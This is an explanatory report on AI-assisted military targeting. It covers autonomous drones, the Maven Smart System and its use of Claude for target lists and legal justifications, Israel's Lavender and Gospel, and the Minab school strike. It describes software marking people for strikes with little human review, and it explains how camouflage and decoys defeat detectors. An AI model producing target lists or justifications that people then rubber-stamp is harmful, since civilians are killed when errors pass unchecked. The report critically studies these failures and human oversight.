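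The radar-seeking loitering munitions described earlier are a clearer and much older case. Israel developed one, the Harpy, in the 1980s. Its receiver compares a signal's features, such as frequency and pulse timing, with a stored list. The later Harop added a camera and a link so that an operator could choose the target.

A radar signal is often a better clue than a picture because it gets through cloud and darkness, and civilian cars don't emit the pulses of a missile battery. But the munition can still attack the wrong target if its list of target signals is too broad, as the Patriot's missile criteria were in 2003. For example, warships and fishing boats can carry the same commercial navigation radar. Russia and Ukraine both operate air-defence radars of Soviet design, so a matching signal might come from a friendly battery. The receiver also can't detect people or an ambulance next to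 the radar.

### How visual recognition fails

A drone that searches by camera has to recognise objects that soldiers often try to hide. Camouflage cut the score of the TNO vehicle detector described earlier by about a third. A drone that misses a camouflaged tank does not necessarily endanger civilians, but it may keep searching and find something else. Decoys cause the opposite error, because a wooden or inflatable tank copies the features that the software looks for. Usually the attacker only wastes a drone.

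Fog, dusk and smoke hide details that distinguish similar vehicles. Infrared cameras work in the dark, but they record heat, so a painted red cross may be hard to see. Ukrainian developers warn that weather, visibility and electromagnetic interference affect how their software behaves, according to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*.

An operator called Mex told The Gaze that the model on his drones recognises cars, trucks and motorcycles. Soldiers and civilians in Ukraine use all three, so labelling a vehicle correctly does not establish whether it is military.

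People are even harder to target correctly, because the law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and a detector trained to find people will find them too. Raised hands may cover only a few pixels, and a wounded soldier lying still can look like one taking cover. In CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Russian prisoner says he saw only drones on the battlefield until he surrendered. A pilot watching the video can notice a surrender and hold off, but nobody can do this when the drone has no link to a pilot.

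A version of the base-rate problem also affects a searching drone, and it is worse because the drone may attack the first match it finds. Suppose the drone passes 50 civilian trucks and one military truck in random order. Its software recognises the military truck 95% of the time and mistakes each civilian truck for a military one 2% of the time, independently of the others. The drone then has about a 60% chance of hitting the military truck, a 38% chance of hitting a civilian one, and a 2% chance of finding no target.

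A weapon can't hit a civilian truck if there are none in the area it searches. A person chooses that area, and the choice can matter more than the quality of the software. But the person may be wrong about who is there, and civilians can enter the area after launch.

### What the tests measured

None of the makers or armed forces discussed here has published how often these drones attack the wrong object. The most detailed public test took place in Ukraine in September 2026. Seven companies entered drones that had to fly 2 kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice in three attempts.

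That is a low bar, since a drone that hits half the time has a 50% chance of passing, and one that hits 80% of the time has a 90% chance. Six passes out of seven suggest that the drones generally hit more than half the time, but three attempts are too few to show how much more. Neither the ministry nor LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) mentions decoys or civilian vehicles on the course, so the test apparently measured whether a drone could hit its target, but not whether it could tell that target from other vehicles. It is also unclear whether the pilot marked the vehicle first. The ministry says that a human still makes the decision to strike.

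Many Ukrainian developers also want a person to make that decision. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* found them cautious about weapons that rely entirely on AI. DevDroid, one company the BBC visited, makes machine guns with software that can track a target, but a person still controls the guns remotely. A drone programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that existing systems have "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance. The developers' caution is practical as well as moral. Near the front, soldiers of both armies may wear similar clothing and drive similar vehicles, so a drone that attacks any soldier it sees could kill soldiers on its own side.

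Some experts who support automatic target selection told Kramer that weapons should one day be required to carry AI, because an artillery shell or unguided bomb cannot examine what it is about to hit. This argument is reasonable where the alternative is shelling the same area, but much weaker where the alternative is a piloted drone or where an army would not have attacked the area without a drone that could search it.

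### Why there are few reports of mistakes

There is almost no public evidence of misidentified strikes by drones that search for their own targets. The May 2025 incident comes closest, but the facts are uncertain. The lack of evidence could mean that such mistakes are rare or that the drones are rare, but the mistakes would also be unusually hard to discover.

A drone without a link to its operator sends back no video, and Small Wars Journal notes that it may leave no operator logs either. The side that launched it may never learn what it hit unless a person or another drone inspects the site, as the piloted drones did after the reported Ukrainian test. Even then, a photograph of a burnt-out car does not show whether the driver was a soldier or whether he was trying to surrender.

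The people under attack also cannot easily tell whether a drone or its pilot chose the target. Hindustan Times points out that a drone that searches for targets can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that tracks a target its pilot selected. When a drone hits a civilian car, survivors may reasonably assume that a pilot aimed at it. To show otherwise, investigators would need the drone's software, which the explosion often destroys. They could examine the drones in Zaporizhzhia because some failed to explode and the Nvidia computer was unencrypted. If the manufacturer encrypted the next version, that evidence would be much harder to read.

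## Software that finds and ranks targets for people to approve

Unlike a drone that has lost its link to its operator, targeting support software requires a person to approve a target before it is attacked. How much that approval protects civilians depends on what the person can see and how long they look at it.

### From raw data to a recommendation

Armed forces collect far more images and signals than people can examine. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review the pictures its satellites took in a single day. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some US drones filmed around the clock, but nobody watched the footage.

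Suppose an army wants to find a truck that carries a rocket launcher. The software first places drone video, radar images, intercepted radio signals and old database entries on one map. If a drone films a truck entering a wood and a radio signal comes from the same wood, both appear at the same point, even if the signal didn't come from the truck.

Image-recognition software then detects the truck, draws a box around it and labels it a launcher. An analyst can confirm or correct the label. The software ranks the launcher against other possible targets, for example by how much damage each could do. To match the launcher with a weapon, it compares each available aircraft's distance, time to strike and fuel. An officer reviews the target and the options on a screen, then approves the attack, rejects it or asks for more information.

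Every step after detection depends on the label. If the software mislabels a mobile crane as a launcher, it will rank the crane as a launcher and find a suitable aircraft, and the finished recommendation will look much like a correct one. The officer who approves targets can reject a false positive, but cannot notice a launcher that the software never displayed.

### Recognising objects and inferring membership

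An analyst who doubts that software has correctly labelled a launcher can check its shape in the image. Membership of an armed group usually can't be seen, especially when a fighter is at home in ordinary clothes, so software that scores people has to infer it from records such as phone calls, contacts and addresses.

Human Rights Watch (2024) describes one method, positive unlabelled learning, in its analysis of the Israeli military's digital tools. Developers give an algorithm data on people the army already considers militants and on a much larger population that nobody has classified. The algorithm learns which characteristics are common among the suspected militants and scores everyone else by how closely they match. Officers then set the score above which a person becomes a possible target.

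The method is practical because it does not need a list of confirmed civilians, but without such a list its errors are hard to count. An unclassified man with a high score could be an undiscovered fighter or a civilian with similar habits, and only further investigation can show which.

A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists characteristics that could raise a person's score, including sharing a chat group with a known militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Civilians also change phones and addresses more often during a war, because they flee their homes, lose their phones and borrow others. The scores could therefore become less reliable during a war, when an army most wants to use them.

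### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in April 2017, when the US deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work, set up a team to bring AI into military intelligence. The team's first task was to sort through drone video. It had six members at first, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, but American forces were soon using its technology against Islamic State. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over.

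OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military with Project Maven* (2024) describes the first time American soldiers struck a target that an AI program had located and identified. The target was a tank in an exercise at Fort Liberty. By early 2024, Maven's algorithms were locating rocket launchers in Yemen.

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, is the project's main software platform. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. It puts a yellow box around a possible target in live video. The user can select the target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result, all in one program. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying that commanders previously had to consult "eight or nine systems".

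In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The staff numbers do not support the claim about rigor and judgment, because they do not include a count of wrong targets.

According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeats, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

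Those percentages do not separate missed targets from false positives, and only a false positive leads directly to an attack on a civilian. The figures also describe an older version of the system. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no new accuracy rate. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in the Iran war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

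A better image detector would also help less with buildings than with vehicles. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thought it was effective in large offensives against targets in the open. A building is easy to see, but an image may not show who uses it. The software depends on its records for that, and the record for the school in Minab was out of date.

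### Claude and the pace of strikes on Iran

Maven also includes Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. Such a model learns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions and summarise or write documents. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and CSIS reports that Maven has used Anthropic's models for its language functions since then.

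According to Klare, commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After an attack, the system can review damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. Military Times reports that Claude also drafts legal justifications for the strikes. A justification drafted from the same records as the target list is not an independent check, because it can repeat errors in those records. For example, if the records label a school as a barracks, the draft can justify striking it on the grounds that barracks are lawful targets.

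Public evidence shows more about what Claude can do in Maven than about what it did in any particular strike. CSIS relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents and on Palantir's demonstrations, one of which showed an imaginary scenario. Accounts of the first day of the Iran war differ. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in those 24 hours, and Military Times reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets, but that figure may be the number struck rather than the number suggested. Responsible Statecraft reports that the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude until it found a replacement, despite its dispute with Anthropic.

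CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The total averages one target struck every 86 seconds, but this doesn't show how quickly people made decisions, since planners can prepare an attack on a fixed site months ahead. If a cell of 20 people had worked around the clock that day and divided all 1,000 targets among themselves, they could have spent about 29 minutes reviewing each one.

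The pace later fell. Al-Monitor cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, and the White House count of more than 13,000 in 38 days averages about 340 a day. But planners probably found more of the later targets during the war, so reviewers may have had less time for each one than for each first-day target.

### What Israeli officers said about the Gospel and Lavender

Most of what outsiders know about Israel's targeting software comes from unnamed intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. The outlets' first investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023), described a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack, including the homes of suspected militants.

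The Gospel greatly increased the supply of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said his forces had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas in 2021 a new AI-assisted system produced 100 a day. In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, Israel attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. In its 51-day war of 2014, it had attacked an average of at most 122 a day.

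Finding more targets does not necessarily mean choosing worse ones. The Israeli military said the Gospel helped it do great damage to the enemy and little to civilians. Critics quoted in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) called that claim unproven at best. One officer told +972 Magazine that his unit worked from a checklist, had no time to examine targets in depth, and felt "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

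The second system, Lavender, marks people as potential targets. Six intelligence officers interviewed for *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) said that the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked 37,000 people.

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that it was right about 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, checking all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours of work, compared with 18,500 hours at half an hour each.

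If 10% of the people Lavender marked were errors, 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. Because of the base-rate problem, Lavender could make that many errors in a population of 2.3 million while wrongly marking only about one civilian in 600.

The true number could be higher, for three reasons:

- Officers moved the threshold. On days when they ran short of targets they lowered it, and one said that the software then began marking police officers and civil defence workers. The 10% figure came from one check and may not apply to the longest lists.
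- The checkers may have counted some civilians as correct. Abraham describes the test as one of "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its armed wing. A source who worked with the developers said that the training data included civil defence workers.
- The totals fit together poorly. If 90% of the 37,000 were militants, Lavender had found 33,300 of them, but Israel estimated that Hamas had only about 30,000 members in Gaza. Lavender also covered Palestinian Islamic Jihad, so the figures are possible, but the software would have had to find nearly every member of both groups unless Islamic Jihad was large.

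The sample is a smaller worry. If the staff checked 300 names at random, sampling error alone would mean the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13%.

Even when the army had marked the right person, it could be wrong about where he was. A tool called "Where's Daddy?" used phone locations to alert officers when a target entered a place, often his family home. People in Gaza often lost their phones or gave them to relatives, and Abraham reports that some strikes hit homes when the target was not there.

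Many of the deaths that the officers described were civilian deaths that the army had accepted in advance, not results of misidentification. Two of the officers said that, early in the war, the army allowed strikes to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Software that identified every target correctly would not have prevented those deaths.

### The Israeli military's denial and the evidence since

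The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) says it is "completely false" that these systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike unlawfully. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, the IDF (2024) says that the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research and that Lavender organises existing intelligence. The table compares the IDF's account of Lavender with the officers' account.

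| | Officers quoted by Abraham | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that rates how likely each person is to be a militant | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
| What a person's inclusion means | Officers treated it much like an order | It cannot be the sole basis for identifying a target |
| Human review | About 20 seconds for a junior militant | An analyst examines the intelligence, and an authorised officer must approve the target |
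| Expected civilian deaths | A fixed allowance for each junior militant | A separate assessment for every strike |

The last three rows could partly be reconciled. The IDF is describing what its rules require, while the officers are describing what they did in the first weeks of the war, and soldiers can break rules or receive temporary permission to work around them. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the two accounts partly consistent, and raises the question of what vetting happens after the software's first look. For any particular strike, the IDF's records of who reviewed the target, and for how long, could answer that question, but its rules do not.

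The first row is a dispute about what the software does, and the evidence is against the IDF. The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But the head of AI at its signals intelligence unit gave a presentation in February 2023 describing a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in 2021. He said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was either Lavender or another program based on the same technology. Even if it was another program, the IDF's denial is hard to reconcile with the presentation.

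Later work has supported parts of the press account. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that works like "Where's Daddy?", and *Kill Lists*, in the London Review of Books, reported that its own sources had confirmed wide use of all three tools in Gaza. The Guardian's story is weaker support because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024).

Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military had used the tools, or how far it had combined them with other intelligence. The claims of a 10% error rate and 20-second reviews still rest on the officers' testimony, which is credible because several of them had used the system and some defended it. One senior officer said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But six officers cannot show how every unit worked, or how many people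 died because Lavender had marked them.

### When approval is a formality

Maven and Israel's tools recommend targets, and people separately decide whether to attack, so the tools are not autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch accepts this even though it campaigns for a treaty banning such weapons and could have strengthened its case by counting these tools among them.

It argues, however, that the tools cause similar problems because users cannot easily check their output and may trust it too much. Abraham's sources described an extreme case in which officers treated the software's output "as if it were a human decision". Commanders chose a population and a threshold, and the software determined which people in that population to mark. Similarly, the crew of a radar-seeking munition leaves the choice of radar to the weapon.

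An officer can still refuse the software's recommendation, and a commander can suspend the whole system overnight, whereas an autonomous munition may be impossible to recall after launch. The officer who approves a target can also be asked to explain the decision. These safeguards protect civilians only if the officer has enough information to recognise a mistake.

A quick check of a target's sex, for example, removes few errors, because a male police officer or a man who shares a fighter's name passes it as easily as a fighter does. Suppose the software marks 100 people, of whom 90 are male fighters, 8 are male civilians and 2 are female civilians. An officer who rejects every woman lowers the share of civilians from 10% to about 8%.

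Reviewers who approve nearly every recommendation may be careless, or the recommendations may be good. Counting how many known errors they catch would be a stronger test. Neither CSIS nor Klare gives that figure for Maven or says how long American officers spent on each target in Iran. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House, who warns that approval could become "a mere formality". This is a risk for Maven, and there is testimony that it happened with Lavender.

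## The missile strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood beside an IRGC naval base, and an American target database still listed it as part of the base. According to officials familiar with an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, the site went through Maven and several human reviews without anyone correcting the record.

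Videos, satellite images and lists of names document the strike, but the explanation for it comes mostly from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously, because the Pentagon has not released its findings.

### The morning of the strike

The strike happened on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Boys had classes on the ground floor and girls on the floor above. Some pupils were the children of officers at the base and others came from local families, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Bombs began falling on Tehran around 09:40. When the staff in Minab heard the news, they decided to send the children home and telephoned their parents. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close.

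Many parents had not yet arrived when the first missile hit. Airwars (2026), a London-based group that tracks civilian deaths in war, collected survivors' accounts. One teacher said she was in the schoolyard with her preschool class at about 11:16 when a missile struck the school steps, and that a second hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff moved pupils into the prayer room and called their parents between the explosions, and that the second missile hit that area too. The doctor's account suggests a longer gap, and a photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) puts the two strikes about 40 minutes apart.

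Accounts also differ on the number of missiles. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports two Tomahawk cruise missiles. Several witnesses also described two, but a spokesman for Iran's education ministry said three. The Associated Press could not verify how many hit the school. Explosions nearby may have confused people, since Amnesty International found that the same attack hit 12 structures in the base next door.

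### How many people died

The highest death tolls came from Iran in the first weeks. In March, Iranian officials reported at least 175 deaths, according to *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a New York Times report by Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues. State media settled on 168. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the count to 156.

| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
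|---|---|---|
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Most |
| Iranian officials, March 2026 | At least 175 | Most |

The Airwars minimum of 157 deaths is the most reliable figure because the group identified each person by name. The children killed were all 13 or younger, and 26 of the adults worked at the school. At least 95 other people were injured.

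Difficulty identifying the bodies explains the early overcount. A spokesman for the Iranian parliament's health commission said that about 40% of them could not be identified at first, and many families had to wait for DNA tests. But Iran kept using the number 168 after its prosecutor had dropped it, and its footballers wore it on pins when they arrived at the World Cup.

Some people doubted that so many children had died. An Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that nobody outside the regime had confirmed the toll, and asked what 65 boys would be doing in a girls' school. The school taught boys as well as girls, and the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead. Airwars has since found independent sources for nearly all the names on the prosecutor's list.

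### Who fired, and at what

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. The United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks, and the New York Times verified a video of one hitting the base beside the school that day. Israel's military told Human Rights Watch (2026) that it was "not aware" of any Israeli strikes in the area. According to Barnes and colleagues, a preliminary US military investigation had concluded by 11 March that American forces were responsible. Bloomberg's sources said that some Pentagon personnel had known this within hours.

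People briefed on the preliminary investigation said that the military had labelled the school building itself as a target. A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran also concluded that the building was "the intended point of impact", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The strike was therefore a misidentification, rather than a case of missiles aimed at the base going astray.

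### How the school kept its military label

The building was originally part of the base. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up separating it from the base. Satellite images reviewed by the New York Times also show that the watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Nobody outside Iran seems to have established exactly when the school opened.

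An analyst could have discovered the change without secret intelligence. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) pointed out that an internet search could have found the school, and that Reuters had found it in a scan of Iranian business listings.

The American record stayed the same. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the armed forces develop targets, sent the building to US Central Command with a code that marked it as military. Officers there used this data to create the coordinates. Barnes and colleagues report that the DIA had historically paid less attention to Iran's navy than to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. When the agency's data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to check them against newer imagery from another agency. The preliminary investigation had not established why nobody did so.

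At least one American analyst had noticed the changes by 2019. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the analyst had logged them in a digital tool that was not connected to the main target database. A US official told the Associated Press much the same, but said that the analyst had identified the building as a school. Reviewers might reasonably overlook a note about new walls, but a note identifying the building as a school should have led them to remove it from every target list.

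The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. The Decoder reports that its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and that the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, so Minab was probably not the only outdated entry.

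The Decoder, citing the New York Times, also reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If that is right, the imagery's age cannot explain the mistake, because an image from 2019 would have shown the fence, the entrances and the playground. Someone either did not look at the image closely or looked at it already believing that the site was a base.

### The checks before launch

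American leaders wanted to paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond, and the IRGC's navy was a high priority for Central Command. According to The New Indian Express (2026), which summarised Bloomberg's findings, negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, and planners had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets within days. With Maven, they did in minutes much of the work on proposed target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. In principle, they could have used the saved time to check old records.

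Several checks could still have caught the error. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a July CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify such intelligence.

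| Check | What happened at Minab | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic review of the target record | Analysts reviewed the building several times but did not correct the entry | Press reports on the inquiry |
| Alerts about old data | Officials ignored them | Three unnamed sources |
| Target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence | Unknown | None |
| Computer comparison of old and new satellite images | Unknown | None |
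| Review by a civilian-harm team | None took place | Unnamed officials in the inquiry |
| No-strike list of protected sites | The list was out of date | A named former Pentagon official |

A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, according to The Decoder. Experts told Albergotti that people usually review targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can request a computer comparison if something seems odd. Both accounts describe normal practice, not what happened in this case. With only the old information, reviewers would have had little reason to request a comparison.

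The strike had no civilian-harm review because of decisions made well before the war. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that commanders had also decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. A reviewer assigned to map the civilians around a target would have been more likely than most to notice a school, but it is unclear from Bloomberg's account whether that would have been enough to prevent the strike.

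The cuts also affected the Pentagon's no-strike list of hospitals, schools and other protected places. Wes Bryant, who worked in the office responsible for updating the list, told the Associated Press that his colleagues knew it was out of date and that the cuts had stopped their work on it.

Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally take part in approving a target. But if they all relied on the same record at Minab, their approvals were not independent checks. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the site's military label stayed high at every stage. Each approval may have reassured the next reviewer.

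The size of the opening attack made some mistakes likely. Even if 99.9% of the target records had been correct, a list of 1,000 targets would have contained one wrong entry on average. To find it, reviewers would have had to check every target against fresh evidence, including those that looked routine.

The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the UN mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not adequately verify it. If so, an old database entry was not the only reason for the strike, because someone also had more specific information about the place and another chance to check it. It is unclear whether "the site" meant the school building or the whole compound.

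### The dispute over AI

Investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs caused the error, but in March officials told Barnes and colleagues that human error was more likely. A week later, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that the people who build target lists over many years were at fault. Maven's AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the base at Minab was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades. Albergotti also argued that AI might have prevented the strike by comparing satellite images or searching the internet.

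Some of this was inference from how the military normally handles such targets. But the same mistake has happened before without modern AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because its maps were out of date. The resulting air strike killed three Chinese citizens. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the building. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

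In September, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but said that users of such tools often develop their own understanding of what the tools do.

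The March and September accounts are compatible on the most important point, that the false identification came from an old record. There is no public evidence that AI created that record or that Claude recommended the school. Bloomberg's sources described a later failure, in which people relied on software for a check it may never have performed. If Maven did not perform that check, it would have displayed outdated and current records in the same way, and the absence of a warning would not have been evidence that the school was a base.

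Palantir's denial may therefore describe its contract correctly, and Maven may still have been part of the cause. The company has an interest in avoiding blame. According to a person familiar with the matter, it has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that Maven did not do this adequately before.

Maven may also have contributed by recommending the site as a target. Bloomberg's sources said that the site entered Maven with its old classification, alongside other potential targets, and that the system recommended it for the first day of strikes. If the ranking was largely automatic, the software made the error more dangerous by prioritizing an outdated entry, but the ranking made little difference if planners had already decided to hit every building of the IRGC's navy. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish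 that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

CNN's sources complicate the claim of overreliance. If the platform displayed alerts about old data, people trusted those warnings too little. Both accounts could be true if the alerts and Maven's AI were separate functions, or if different people handled them. The alerts may also have been too general to help, since an alert that appears on hundreds of old records gives a reviewer no particular reason to stop at one of them. Maven's logs for the target would probably settle much of this, since they could show which label, images and warnings each person had on the screen.

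### The UN mission's findings

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022, published its report on 17 September 2026. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. The finding covers the Minab strike and a strike the same day on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd. The Lamerd strike killed 22 people, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Central Command denies carrying it out.

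The mission said that the Minab school was clearly identifiable as civilian and that there was no evidence of military use. It concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". In its view, the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. It also took into account what it called the "deprioritisation" of civilian-harm mitigation in American leaders' public statements (The Indian Express, *A UN mission says the US likely committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026).

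Iran did not let the mission into the country. The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the Council that the investigators had interviewed 73 witnesses and examined satellite imagery, videos and 75 documents from Iran's government, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). Those totals cover the whole report, much of which deals with Iran's killing and torture of protesters. Hossain did not mention any American military records among the evidence.

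That gap hardly affects the findings about the building, which anyone could see from above. It matters much more for recklessness, which depends on what people knew before they fired. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the target did not know the building was a school. The analyst who had noticed the changes apparently had no part in the strike. If an institution holds information that none of its decision-makers has seen, it is hard to show that a particular person knowingly took the risk. The alerts that CNN's sources described would be better evidence of recklessness if investigators could show who dismissed them and that they applied to this target.

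Lawyers disagree about how convincing the mission's case is. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but that the failure in this case was so apparent that it would be hard to deny that the targeteers at least consciously accepted the risk. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) calls the mission's analysis unconvincing. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

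A violation of the laws of war is easier to establish than a war crime because it does not require proof of what an individual knew. Human Rights Watch's Washington director said in the organisation's *Iran* (2026), published after the first reports of outdated data, that the attack "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

### The official American position

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Donald Trump said in early March that Iran had carried out the strike, and then that he did not know enough about it. In June he said "nobody" had purposefully attacked the school. On 14 July he told Fox News he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. The government came closest to an acknowledgement in a statement, recorded by Airwars, that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on an IRGC base.

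The White House and the State Department rejected the UN mission's report. A White House spokesperson called the Human Rights Council's work "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. In their published statements, neither disputed any specific finding about Minab.

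In March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth "when we have it". Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. CNN has reported that the military delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

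The Defense Department took responsibility for the 2021 Kabul drone strike and explained its operations in less than a month. Nearly seven months after the Minab strike, a Pentagon spokesperson said only that the incident remained under investigation.

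## What human control over a strike requires

People approved the school in Minab as a target, and a person fired both missiles at Flight 752. A rule requiring a person to take part in every attack would not have prevented either strike. Campaigners, philosophers and governments have therefore tried to describe what else a person needs to control an attack.

### From a campaign phrase to a theory

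The British weapons-policy organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in its 2013 paper *Killer Robots*. The British government had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had called letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors "only a small technical step" and argued that this could be legal. Article 36 wanted the government to explain what it meant by human control, since someone sets the terms of the mission even for a fully autonomous weapon.

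Article 36 set three requirements for meaningful human control. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular target was suggested, and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 applied these requirements to each individual attack. One attack can include several objects, but a person loses meaningful control if the weapon goes on to make further attacks that each need new consideration.

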